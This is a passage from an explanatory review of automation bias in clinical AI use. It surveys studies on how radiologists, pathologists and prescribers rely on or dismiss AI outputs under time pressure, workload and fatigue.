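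Trust can also make clinicians more confident without any new evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Counting only changed diagnoses would miss this effect, even though a more confident doctor is presumably less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

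### Where radiologists look

These results don't show whether radiologists who accepted a wrong output had looked at the image less, or had looked properly and then deferred to the AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system. The system scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked only those that scored at least 10.

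The researchers chose a set of mammograms with many AI errors. The AI missed cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm on another 14 that had no cancer. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to between five and six. Their eyes also came to rest on fewer spots per second, 0.44 with AI compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less and paused less when the AI had not highlighted the right area.

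The change in looking was small, however. The median reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing, and the difference over that time was less than one fixation. An average over the whole image could hide a larger drop where the cancer was. Some readers may also have looked straight at the cancer and still missed it, like the students who opened the right readings in the capsule but did not take them in.

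The false alarms had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. The readers' median specificity, the share of the 14 cancer-free mammograms that they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Their fixations on these mammograms were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms.) Hall takes the result as a sign that radiologists are suitably sceptical of the AI's marks.

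But the readers may have been trusting the AI here too. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with AI. Readers who were already worried about a region may have found a score of 35 reassuring. If so, they relied on the AI for both groups, and it happened to help them with the healthy women and mislead them about the cancers.

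The readers may also simply have become less willing to call women back for tests by the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. All of them read without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the set a second time. Even so, a fall from ten cancers to five or six is large, and it is hard to believe that a six-week gap alone would make such experienced readers so much worse.

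The researchers also found that the AI's correct outputs did not change how people looked at the mammograms. But the set contained only six mammograms that the AI had correctly cleared, so the study could easily have missed a change there. A change might be expected, because a reader who sees no mark cannot tell whether the AI has missed something.

Radiologists can look at less of an image with AI support and still read it more accurately. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eye movements of 12 breast radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers instead of 4.4. Their accuracy, measured as the chance that a reader rates a random mammogram with cancer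 as more suspicious than a random one without (the area under the curve), rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Reading time did not change significantly.

These radiologists appear to have shifted their attention from the rest of the breast to the places the AI marked. This helps when the AI marks the right places and does harm only when the cancer lies elsewhere. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in Taib and colleagues' set because the researchers had selected for such cases. Their result is a reasonable guide to what happens when the AI fails, but it exaggerates how often the AI would fail in a screening clinic.

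Tools do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot study with chest X-rays, readers took longer when the software drew boxes on the image. They found the lesions sooner and then spent more time on them.

### Reading times in a working hospital

Eye trackers are hard to use in everyday work, but hospital computers record when a radiologist opens and finishes with an image. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) used these records from 11 radiologists in a South Korean hospital from September to December 2021. An AI system analysed every chest X-ray, but the radiologists could see its results in only two of the four months. The study covered 18,680 X-rays.

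| What the AI found | Average reading time with its results hidden | Average reading time with its results shown |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Some abnormality | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

Radiologists who could see the AI's results finished about a sixth sooner when it found nothing, but took about as long as before when it found something. This is consistent with treating a clean result as a reason to stop looking, and also with sensibly checking less when an error is less likely. The study did not measure whether they missed anything, so it cannot show whether they checked too little.

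Differences between the two periods could also explain part of the time saved. When the radiologists could see the AI's results, their patients were slightly younger and more often outpatients, and fewer of the X-rays showed abnormalities. Shin and colleagues suspect that some radiologists used the scores in the worklist to pick out easy cases. Comparing only X-rays that the AI classified as normal reduces this problem, but some normal X-rays are still easier to read than others. The measured time also includes writing the report, so the saving may have come partly from typing "normal" with less hesitation.

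A clean result from an AI does not make radiologists hurry everywhere. Shin and colleagues cite a health-screening study by Kim and colleagues in which an earlier version of the same software raised the median reading time from 14 to 19 seconds. Radiologists in that study spent longer on normal X-rays and less time on abnormal ones. Shin and colleagues suggest that the different patients and the older version's simpler display could explain the difference from their own results.

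### Why misplaced trust lasts

Clinicians seldom find out that an output they accepted was wrong. If an emergency doctor doubts a "normal" label and orders a scan, the scan will soon show whether the tool was wrong, but nobody scans the patients the doctor sends home after accepting the label. The doctor therefore learns about the tool mainly from the cases where they distrusted it.

False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. If a radiologist recalls a woman because of an AI's mark and further tests find nothing, the clinic knows that the alarm was false. A missed cancer may be discovered only as an *interval cancer*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that this can happen up to two years after the mammogram. Dense tissue hides some interval cancers and others grow quickly after the screening, so even a radiologist who hears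 of one may not learn whether the AI or anyone else made a mistake.

A large screening programme can measure these misses, but a single radiologist can hardly do so from experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. The AI-supported group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The AI-supported group therefore did no worse, which is good evidence that trust in AI did not cancel out its benefits in that trial. But at that rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have only about eight interval cancers. If careless checking raised the number to ten, the radiologist could not distinguish the increase from chance.

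Faster feedback may not solve the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a new drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, 30 of whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

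In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and AI label | Patients treated | Correct effectiveness rating | Physicians' average rating |
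|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 89% | 50 | 69.5 |
| 1, low sensitivity | 56% | 50 | 51.0 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 78% | 0 | 67.6 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 37% | 0 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and believed it worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also believed a useless drug worked.

The physicians' treatment decisions partly hid the error in the first experiment. They treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates the experimenters had set, about 19 of the first group and 14 of the second would get better. The label therefore seemed to predict recovery, but only because the physicians had followed it and treated more of those patients. To detect the error, they had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated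 patients.

The same thing could happen with a hospital tool that predicts who will benefit from intensive care. If doctors give more care to the patients it selects, those patients may do better even when the selection is worthless.

This explanation does not work for the second experiment, in which about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would recover whatever the physicians did. The average physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. Vinas and colleagues attribute the mistake to an *illusion of causality*. People who often give a drug and often see patients recover tend to credit the drug, without asking how many would have recovered untreated.

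Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no prior knowledge to check the AI against, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The data partly support this argument. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, observed recovery rates will often differ by 14 percentage points or more by chance, even when the true rates are equal. A physician who already believed the label made a modest difference could not have ruled that out from these patients alone.

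The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. Chance could make a useless drug look somewhat effective, but an average rating of nearly 68 is far beyond what the outcomes supported. The physicians did not need to know anything about the disease to see that untreated patients recovered just as often. Still, this was an online task in which participants reported their own profession, chose between two actions, and had no medical history to consult. A doctor with a real patient would have much more information, some of which might contradict the label.

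This result is compatible with the capsule experiment, where one early failure made such a difference, because a student in the capsule could see that a particular diagnosis was wrong. Vinas and colleagues' physicians could not tell from any single patient that the labels were wrong, since some patients recover and others do not even when predictions are accurate. Many other medical outputs cannot be checked against a single patient either. If a tool gives a patient a 10% risk of sepsis and the patient develops it, the tool may have been right, and a clinician would need many such patients to find out.

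These physicians also trusted the AI without any record of its performance. The instructions did not say whether anyone had tested it, and Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed someone had. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study also had limited experience with AI. So a long run of correct outputs cannot be the main reason for the deference in these two studies. Clinicians may trust a tool from the first day because a regulator has approved it or their hospital has bought it.

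Early computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, is a reason for caution about that kind of credit. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that clinics in the United States adopted CAD widely after its approval, and insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the expected benefit. Pesapane thinks this was partly because of how radiologists read alongside the software. The lack of benefit does not prove him right, but RSNA also notes that several studies found that CAD could make radiologists' performance worse.

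### When the record no longer applies

A tool's record shows how a particular version performed on particular patients and equipment. A clinician who has learned to trust the tool may not notice when one of these changes.

A change of patients alone can make a "normal" label much less safe. Suppose a tool detects 90% of diseased patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. In a screening clinic where 1% of people have the disease, for every 10,000 people tested it would label 10 ill people and 8,910 healthy people "normal", so the label would be wrong about once in 890 times. In an emergency department where 20% have the disease, it would label 200 ill people and 7,200 healthy people "normal", so the label would be wrong once in 37 times. The tool's overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so that figure would not reveal the difference. A doctor who moved from the clinic to the emergency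 department and kept the same habits would be accepting a label that is wrong 24 times as often.

A tool's ability to tell sick people from healthy ones may change. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it on other patients. Its area under the curve was only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to the review, routine use had not revealed the problem.

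Changing equipment can have a similar effect. tportal's *AI otkriva više slučajeva raka dojke od liječnika, no postoji kvaka*, a Croatian news report, describes a study by Google, the NHS and Imperial College London that used about 115,000 mammograms from five British screening centres. The AI's false positives doubled when radiologists began using a different mammography machine. Staff would probably notice that increase, but they would be much less likely to notice if a new machine made the AI miss twice as many cancers.

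Software updates carry the same risk. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to an AI's good performance might overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. For example, if an update raises a tool's error rate from 0.3% to 1%, a doctor who checks one output in five and catches 80% of the errors in those will go from finding an error about once in 2,000 outputs to once in 625. After 1,000 outputs from the updated version, there is still a one in five chance that the doctor has found no errors.

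Clinicians can also trust a tool too little. tportal reports that in the British study, the AI correctly identified 93 cancers that doctors then dismissed when they settled disagreements between readers, often because they were unsure how the system had reached its conclusion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency algorithmic aversion. A hospital that warns its staff about a tool's errors therefore has to be careful that they do not start to ignore its correct findings.

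## Time pressure and workload

The emergency doctor with the full waiting room can be busy in three ways. An ambulance crew may need a decision about one patient within minutes. The doctor may be doing several things at once, such as answering a nurse's question about another patient while reading the chest X-ray. And thirty more people may be waiting, so every minute spent on the X-ray makes them wait longer. "Workload" can mean any of these, but each would reduce checking in a different way, so an experiment on deadlines is weak evidence about the effect of long patient lists.

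A check is worth making when p × h × L > c, and a deadline mainly lowers h, the chance that the check reveals the error. If a two-minute search of a film reveals 80% of the tool's errors and a ten-second glance reveals 20%, a doctor with only ten seconds can expect to catch just 20% of them. A doctor without time even for a glance has to choose between the output and a first impression, and the output may well be the better guess.

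Doing several things at once also lowers h, even when there is enough time. A doctor may open last year's X-ray, turn away to answer a question, and come back believing they have compared the two films. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that cognitive overload can promote default thinking instead of conscious analysis. The best evidence that competing tasks matter is still the 1993 flight simulation, in which people monitored the gauges well when that was their only task.

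A high volume of cases raises c because each check also delays the patients who are waiting. A two-minute check takes only the doctor's time when the waiting room is empty, but with thirty people waiting, it also delays each of them by two minutes, or an hour in total. A doctor who then checks only the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, or whose errors would be most dangerous, is following the rule. To demonstrate a departure from the rule, an experiment has to show that busy people check less than the errors and the stakes warrant, not just that they follow a tool more often.

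A study of whether time pressure makes clinicians accept machine outputs needs a comparison without the tool, because time pressure makes decisions worse even without one. Pulse Today's *Time pressure reduces GPs' adherence to guidelines* describes a study in which 34 Greek general practitioners (GPs) worked through four cases of viral respiratory infection without such a tool. They followed guidelines less closely under time pressure.

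### Ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how a deadline affected 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a microscope image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Counting would be more accurate, but it takes so long that pathologists normally estimate by eye.

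The participants made estimates for 20 images alone and, two weeks later, for the same 20 with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI's mistakes were genuine errors by a cell-detection model, which the researchers had trained on one collection of images and used on images from three. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

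The table shows how far the estimates were from the true figure on average, in percentage points.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The AI made the estimates significantly more accurate. The time limit had no significant effect overall, although the unaided estimates were worse under the limit when tested separately.

To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a cut-off that one sequencing method requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. There were 19 such cases with the time limit and 19 without it. Participants who had been wrong alone followed the AI to the correct side 29 times, so at this cut-off the AI did slightly more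 harm than good, even though it improved the estimates on average.

The deadline may have made a difference even though the counts were identical. With 19 cases in each set of 280, the data are compatible with a rise or fall of roughly four percentage points, which would be large compared with 7%. The 7% is also a share of all estimates, not just those where the AI was wrong and the participant had been right.

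The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the time limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but they compared the averages without testing the difference. The errors varied so much from case to case that, with 19 cases on each side, the 8.4-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

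There is better evidence that participants relied more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues fitted this equation to the estimates:

final estimate = constant + a × own first estimate + b × AI's prediction

| | Weight of own estimate (a) | Weight of AI's prediction (b) |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten seconds | 0.50 | 0.48 |

If the AI's prediction was 20 points higher, the final estimate was about 8 points higher without the time limit and nearly 10 points higher with it. A second measure, similar to the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

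Part of the change in the equation may be an artefact. When the participants worked alone, they also had a countdown for half of the images. An estimate made in ten seconds is a less reliable guide to what the pathologist would think of the image on another day, so it predicts the final estimate less well. The AI's prediction can then have more weight in the equation even if the pathologist relies on it no more than before.

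The participants also had good reason to rely on the AI more. The countdown made their own estimates worse but did nothing to the AI's. If the two make independent errors, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's prediction is

(typical own error)² / ((typical own error)² + (typical AI error)²)

The participants' unaided error rose from 13.6 points without a time limit to 15.3 with one, so its square rose by about 27%. If 0.41 was the right weight for the AI without the time limit, the best weight with the time limit was about 0.47, almost exactly what the participants gave it. This calculation is rough, because a pathologist and an AI looking at the same cells will share some of their errors, but it suggests that the participants adjusted about as much as a sensible person would.

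Giving the AI more weight can be sensible overall and still hurt particular patients. A pathologist who does this on every image will do better on most of them but worse on those where the AI is badly wrong, because the pathologist doesn't know which those are. This would explain larger errors under time pressure even if no one became careless.

Ten seconds may also be a mild deadline for this task. Pathologists usually estimate tumour cells quickly by eye, and they can check the AI's number the same way. If checking an output meant reading a patient's notes, ten seconds would make checking impossible. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting rather than from a countdown on each one.

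### Interruptions and long drug lists

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, increased participants' workload without setting a deadline. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe drugs for nine fictitious patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing system flagged the dangerous drug in three cases, missed it and flagged a safe one in another three, and gave no alerts in the remaining three.

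Some cases were simple, with three drugs to prescribe, and others were complex, with eight drugs and much more information about the patient. In some of the simple cases, the system interrupted students while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose, for which they had to remember three pieces of information. Students could look up every drug in a built-in reference. The researchers told them the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check.

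| Type of case | Missed the dangerous drug, no alerts | Missed the dangerous drug, wrong alerts | Left out the safe drug, wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

When the alerts were wrong, students missed dangerous drugs far more often than they did without alerts, and in nearly two-thirds of cases they left out a drug the patient needed because the system had flagged it. But neither interruptions nor complexity made these errors significantly more common. Interrupted students followed the false alerts somewhat less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

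The experiment may not have put students under enough pressure to show an effect. After an interruption, their half-finished prescription was still on the screen, and they could take as long as they wanted to resume it. Students without alerts missed about as many dangerous drugs in the complex cases as in the simple ones, which suggests that the complex cases weren't much harder. Since almost four-fifths of the students already missed the dangerous drug in simple cases with wrong alerts, the figure had limited room to rise. Lyell and colleagues say that more demanding competing tasks on a ward might have produced a different result.

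However, students did find the complex cases more demanding, according to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment. It also summarises a 2018 analysis of the students' cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes. Students who missed dangerous drugs had a significantly lower load than those who caught them, which is the opposite of what one would expect if overload caused the errors.

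The most likely explanation is that students who checked less had less to think about. PSQH describes people putting less effort into a task because a machine is also doing it. If that happened here, relying on the tool kept the students' mental load down, and if a hospital asked its doctors how overburdened they felt, those who weren't checking would report less strain. The data don't rule out that the students who felt less burdened differed in some other way, such as knowing too little to see a problem.

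The 2019 analysis also used a log of when students opened the drug reference. Students were about as likely to look up the dangerous drug in complex cases as in simple ones. But those who used the reference spent a smaller share of their time on it in complex cases, 19.5% compared with 33.6%. The median complex case took 5 minutes 25 seconds and the median simple one 2 minutes 45 seconds, so students spent roughly a minute reading the reference in both. Complex cases involved eight drugs instead of three, so that reading time averages about 8 seconds per drug, compared with 18 in simple cases.

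This would fit with people having a fixed amount of effort for checking and spreading it more thinly when there is more to check. The thinner checking did not lead to more errors here, perhaps because much of the reading did not help anyway. With wrong alerts, 46% of students missed the dangerous drug despite opening the entry that would have warned them, as did 35% without alerts.

Alerts also reduced how much students read. Those who used the reference spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. The presence of a tool had a clearer effect on the students' errors than how busy they were.

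*Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) describes a similar experiment with qualified doctors. Twenty-six British GPs each chose drugs for 20 fictitious patients, saw advice that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their choice. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but in 5.2% of cases they switched from a right choice to a wrong one (a "negative consultation"). Goddard had planned to put some of the GPs under time pressure, but dropped this because too few doctors responded to the invitation.

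The experiment could still compare moderately difficult cases with hard ones. The GPs were less confident about the hard cases, but Goddard found no significant difference in negative consultations. There were only about 27 of these among 520 cases, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Goddard also suggests that the rate may have been slightly below the older 6–11% because the GPs could take part online in their free time, with fewer distractions than in a surgery. (A 2014 article by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt appears to report the same experiment.)

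Case difficulty is a poor substitute for time pressure. A hard case makes doctors less confident in their own answer, which gives them a reason to take advice, while time pressure may leave their confidence unchanged but give them no time to look anything up.

### Why experiments with deadlines disagree

Laboratory experiments outside medicine have produced conflicting results on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 conference paper by Rice and colleagues, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*, as evidence that reliance increases, and a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that it decreases.

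In some of the experiments that found more dependence under time pressure, people searched simulated drone images for targets with help from an automated aid. When they had plenty of time, they tended to ignore the advice of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. When they were short of time, they tended to follow its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Time pressure therefore improved their results because they overruled good advice less often. The improvement was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

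In experiments with X-rays of luggage, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each bag, and having less time did not improve their results. The shorter limit made results worse for people with no automated aid and for those who saw the aid's advice before looking at the bag, but not for those who saw it afterward. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

The time a check takes could explain much of this disagreement. If a person needs eight seconds to search a bag properly, a nine-second limit allows a full check, but a 4.5-second limit stops it about halfway. The person then has to rely on either the unfinished search or the aid's advice, whichever they trust more. Following the aid is the better choice when a target is hard to find, because an unfinished search is then of little use, but even a short search gives a good answer when the target is easy to find.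 The order matters as well, because someone who has to take in the advice first has less of the 4.5 seconds left to search the bag.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people planned missile strikes and could ask automation for help. Under time pressure, they asked significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. The number of requests is one measure of reliance, but it does not show whether people accepted the automation's answers without checking them.

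If this explanation is right, deadlines should matter most for outputs that take a long time to check. When a tool marks a spot on an X-ray with a box, a doctor can check it in a few seconds by looking at that spot. A sepsis score that combines dozens of measurements might take ten minutes to check, so a doctor with two minutes has to accept or reject it without a full check. The best test would vary the deadline and the time needed to check the output separately, with the same people and the same tool.

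The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued in 2022 that automation bias increases in urgent situations because there is too little time to consider other information. American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations themselves. Citing automation bias, the FDA did not extend this exemption to software for time-critical decisions in its 2022 guidance, which it revised in January 2026.

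The pathology experiment gives this argument some support because participants leaned more on the AI when they had ten seconds, although it does not show that they abandoned more right answers. The luggage experiments suggest that the order in which people see the advice can matter as much as how urgent the decision is. Regulation can make a tool for urgent decisions more accurate, but it cannot give the clinician more time to check it.

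### Why busy clinicians also dismiss alerts

Busy clinicians override a large share of the warnings their tools give them, so being busy doesn't simply make people accept whatever a tool produces. People usually put these overrides down to *alert fatigue*. In video recordings of 112 consultations with eight British GPs, prescribing software showed 117 alerts. Only three led the GP to check the prescription, and none of those checks changed it.

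Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that alert fatigue is poorly defined. Using health records, they tested whether it comes from cognitive overload caused by the amount of work, its complexity, or the effort of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones. AHRQ PSNet's 2017 summary of the study, under the same title, reports that primary care clinicians were more likely to override alerts when a patient had several, but that overrides were not related to the clinicians' overall workload.

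The number of alerts for one patient seems to matter more than how busy the day is. This fits the idea that sorting good alerts from bad ones takes effort and that people give up when there are too many. But the study was observational, and patients who trigger several alerts may differ from other patients. For example, someone who has safely taken the same five drugs for years can trigger several alerts that the doctor can reasonably override.

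One explanation for why clinicians accept some machine outputs and dismiss others is that workload pushes them towards whichever response takes the least effort, which depends on how the software is designed. A doctor can send a reply drafted by a tool with one click, while rewriting it takes minutes. Closing a prescription warning also takes one click, while following it means choosing another drug and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. On this view, a busy doctor would accept the draft and dismiss the warning because both save effort.

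The students' behaviour in Lyell and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. They could follow an alert by removing the drug from the prescription, but had to give a reason to override it. They followed false alerts in 64% of cases and overrode correct ones in only 8%. For the GPs in the recordings, however, following an alert took more work than ignoring it. They had done most of the work of prescribing before they turned to the computer, so they had already decided what to prescribe when the alert appeared.

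Differences in trust in the alerts could explain these results just as well. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate, and students have little clinical experience to help them question a warning. A GP who has closed hundreds of irrelevant alerts has learned that the next one is probably irrelevant too. If most such alerts are wrong, dismissing them may be reasonable.

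If being busy pushes people towards the easier response, as this explanation implies, then busier clinicians should dismiss more warnings, but Ancker and colleagues found no such relationship. Students with complex cases or interruptions should also have followed more false alerts, but they did not. Ease probably affects what clinicians do with an output, but these studies give little reason to think that the effect is stronger on busy days. A better experiment would present the same recommendation to the same clinicians as a pre-filled order and as a pop-up, under both light and heavy workloads.

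Drafts are especially easy to accept without checking. In a hypothetical case, a patient writes to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee, and the tool drafts a reply saying that she can. Her last blood test showed poor kidney function, which makes ibuprofen risky. The doctor can send the draft in a second but would need a minute to open the blood test. Nothing in the draft prompts the doctor to check, because it reads as smoothly as a reply that took her kidney function into account.

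The number of drafts that doctors send unedited is easy for hospitals to count, but it is a poor measure of uncritical acceptance. If 95 of 100 drafts are fine, a doctor who checks every one carefully will still send 95 unedited. An edit doesn't prove that the doctor checked the draft either, because someone can make the greeting warmer without checking the advice about ibuprofen. A better measure is how many of the five bad drafts reach patients uncorrected. To find that out, researchers have to plant errors or have somebody else review the drafts afterwards.

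### What happens to the time a tool saves

A tool that saves time could give clinicians more opportunity to check its outputs, depending on how the hospital uses that time. In the South Korean hospital that Shin and colleagues studied, radiologists finished reading a chest X-ray 2.3 seconds sooner on average when they could see that the AI had found nothing. Across 1,000 such X-rays, that would save about 38 minutes.

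Radiologists could use those 38 minutes for 19 careful searches of two minutes each. If the hospital instead filled them with about 210 more X-rays at the faster pace, radiologists would have no more time to check than before, and anyone who stopped for a careful search would fall behind. Managers can make this worse by setting a target based on the average reading time with the tool. At 10.8 seconds each, 1,000 X-rays take three hours. A radiologist who also searched one in five of them for two minutes would need nearly seven more hours.

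If patients wait weeks for someone to read their X-rays, reading 210 more may prevent more harm than carefully searching 19. The comparison depends on how often the tool is wrong and how many of its errors a search would catch. If the tool misses something in 1 of every 200 X-rays it calls normal, and the radiologist chooses which to search at random, 19 searches will probably find nothing. The same 19 searches are much more useful if the radiologist can choose X-rays the tool is likely to get wrong, such as those of patients with old surgical scars.

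A radiologist with a long list can spend three minutes on one difficult film and make up the time on the next ten. Experiments with a countdown, such as a fixed ten seconds per image, do not allow this, so they do not test the pressure of a long list. To test the effect of volume, researchers would have to give clinicians lists of different lengths to finish in the same shift, with a few wrong machine outputs in each, and record which films they chose to search.

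## Fatigue and lost sleep

By the end of a night shift, a doctor has usually been awake for most of a day, spent hours looking at screens, and made dozens of decisions about patients. Each of these may affect checking differently. *Sleep loss* makes people less alert, especially in the early morning, when the body clock also lowers alertness. *Time on task* is how long someone has been doing the same thing without a break, such as reading a batch of mammograms. *Decision fatigue* is the supposed tendency to prefer easy options after making many choices in a row.

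Challen and colleagues repeat the claim that people miss a tool's errors at the end of a shift. The claim could refer to any of these, and the reasoning behind it is plausible. Checking feels like more effort to a tired person, which raises c in the rule p × h × L > c. Tiredness also worsens attention, which lowers h. For example, a sleepy doctor may open last year's X-ray and fail to notice what has changed.

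But tired doctors may also take more care, knowing that they are more likely to make mistakes. A doctor whose judgement gets worse overnight also has good reason to rely more on the tool, as the pathologists working against a countdown did. More agreement with the tool at 4 a.m. would therefore not prove that doctors were checking too little.

### Errors without a tool

There is good evidence that tired clinicians make more mistakes of their own. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several experiments in which radiologists read test images when fresh and when tired. The table gives their accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect.

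| Readers and images | What made them tired | Fresh | Tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 radiologists and trainees, bone fractures | A day of clinical work | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| 20 tired and 20 fresh radiologists, major fractures on CT | Eight hours of clinical work | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| 12 radiologists and trainees, bone X-rays | An overnight shift | 0.926 | 0.806 |

In another of these experiments, trainees' accuracy when looking for lung nodules fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, while fully trained radiologists did not get significantly worse. An ordinary working day therefore seems to have a small effect, which experience may reduce. The overnight shift had a much larger effect, although only 12 people took part.

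Hospital records show a similar pattern. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) describes a study of 10,090 body scans read by 32 radiologists who had finished their basic training. The researchers counted an error when a later correction affected the patient's care. The error rate was 2% by day and 3% at night, and 69% of the radiologists did worse at night. In one case, a radiologist reading at 12:30 a.m. found a woman's gallstones but missed a thickened womb lining, which turned out to be a benign polyp.

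The rate also rose within each shift. It was 1.1% in the morning, 2.6% in the afternoon, 2.5% in the evening and 3.7% after midnight. The afternoon and evening rates were almost the same, which suggests that hours of work matter as well as darkness. But patients scanned at some hours may be sicker than those scanned at others. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton warn about this problem in general, giving the example of British patients admitted at weekends, who died more often partly because they were sicker.

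Time on task has less support as a cause of error. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton summarise a trial with data from over a million women in the English breast screening programme, where two people read each mammogram. In half of the pairs, both readers went through a batch of about 35 mammograms in the same order. In the other half, one reader started from the end, so that the two would not be most tired on the same mammograms. If attention faded during a batch, these pairs should have found more cancers, but the odds of finding a cancer were almost identical in the two groups (odds ratio 1.01, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.06). A batch of 35 is short, however, so this result is a poor guide to performance in the eighth hour of a shift.

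Corrections do not always increase at night. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the first drafts of 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists at a hospital near Shanghai with the versions that senior radiologists approved. The seniors made corrections that could matter to the patient in 25.1% of daytime reports and 21.9% of night-time reports, a difference that chance could explain. They also corrected significantly fewer reports in the second half of a shift than in the first, both by day and at night.

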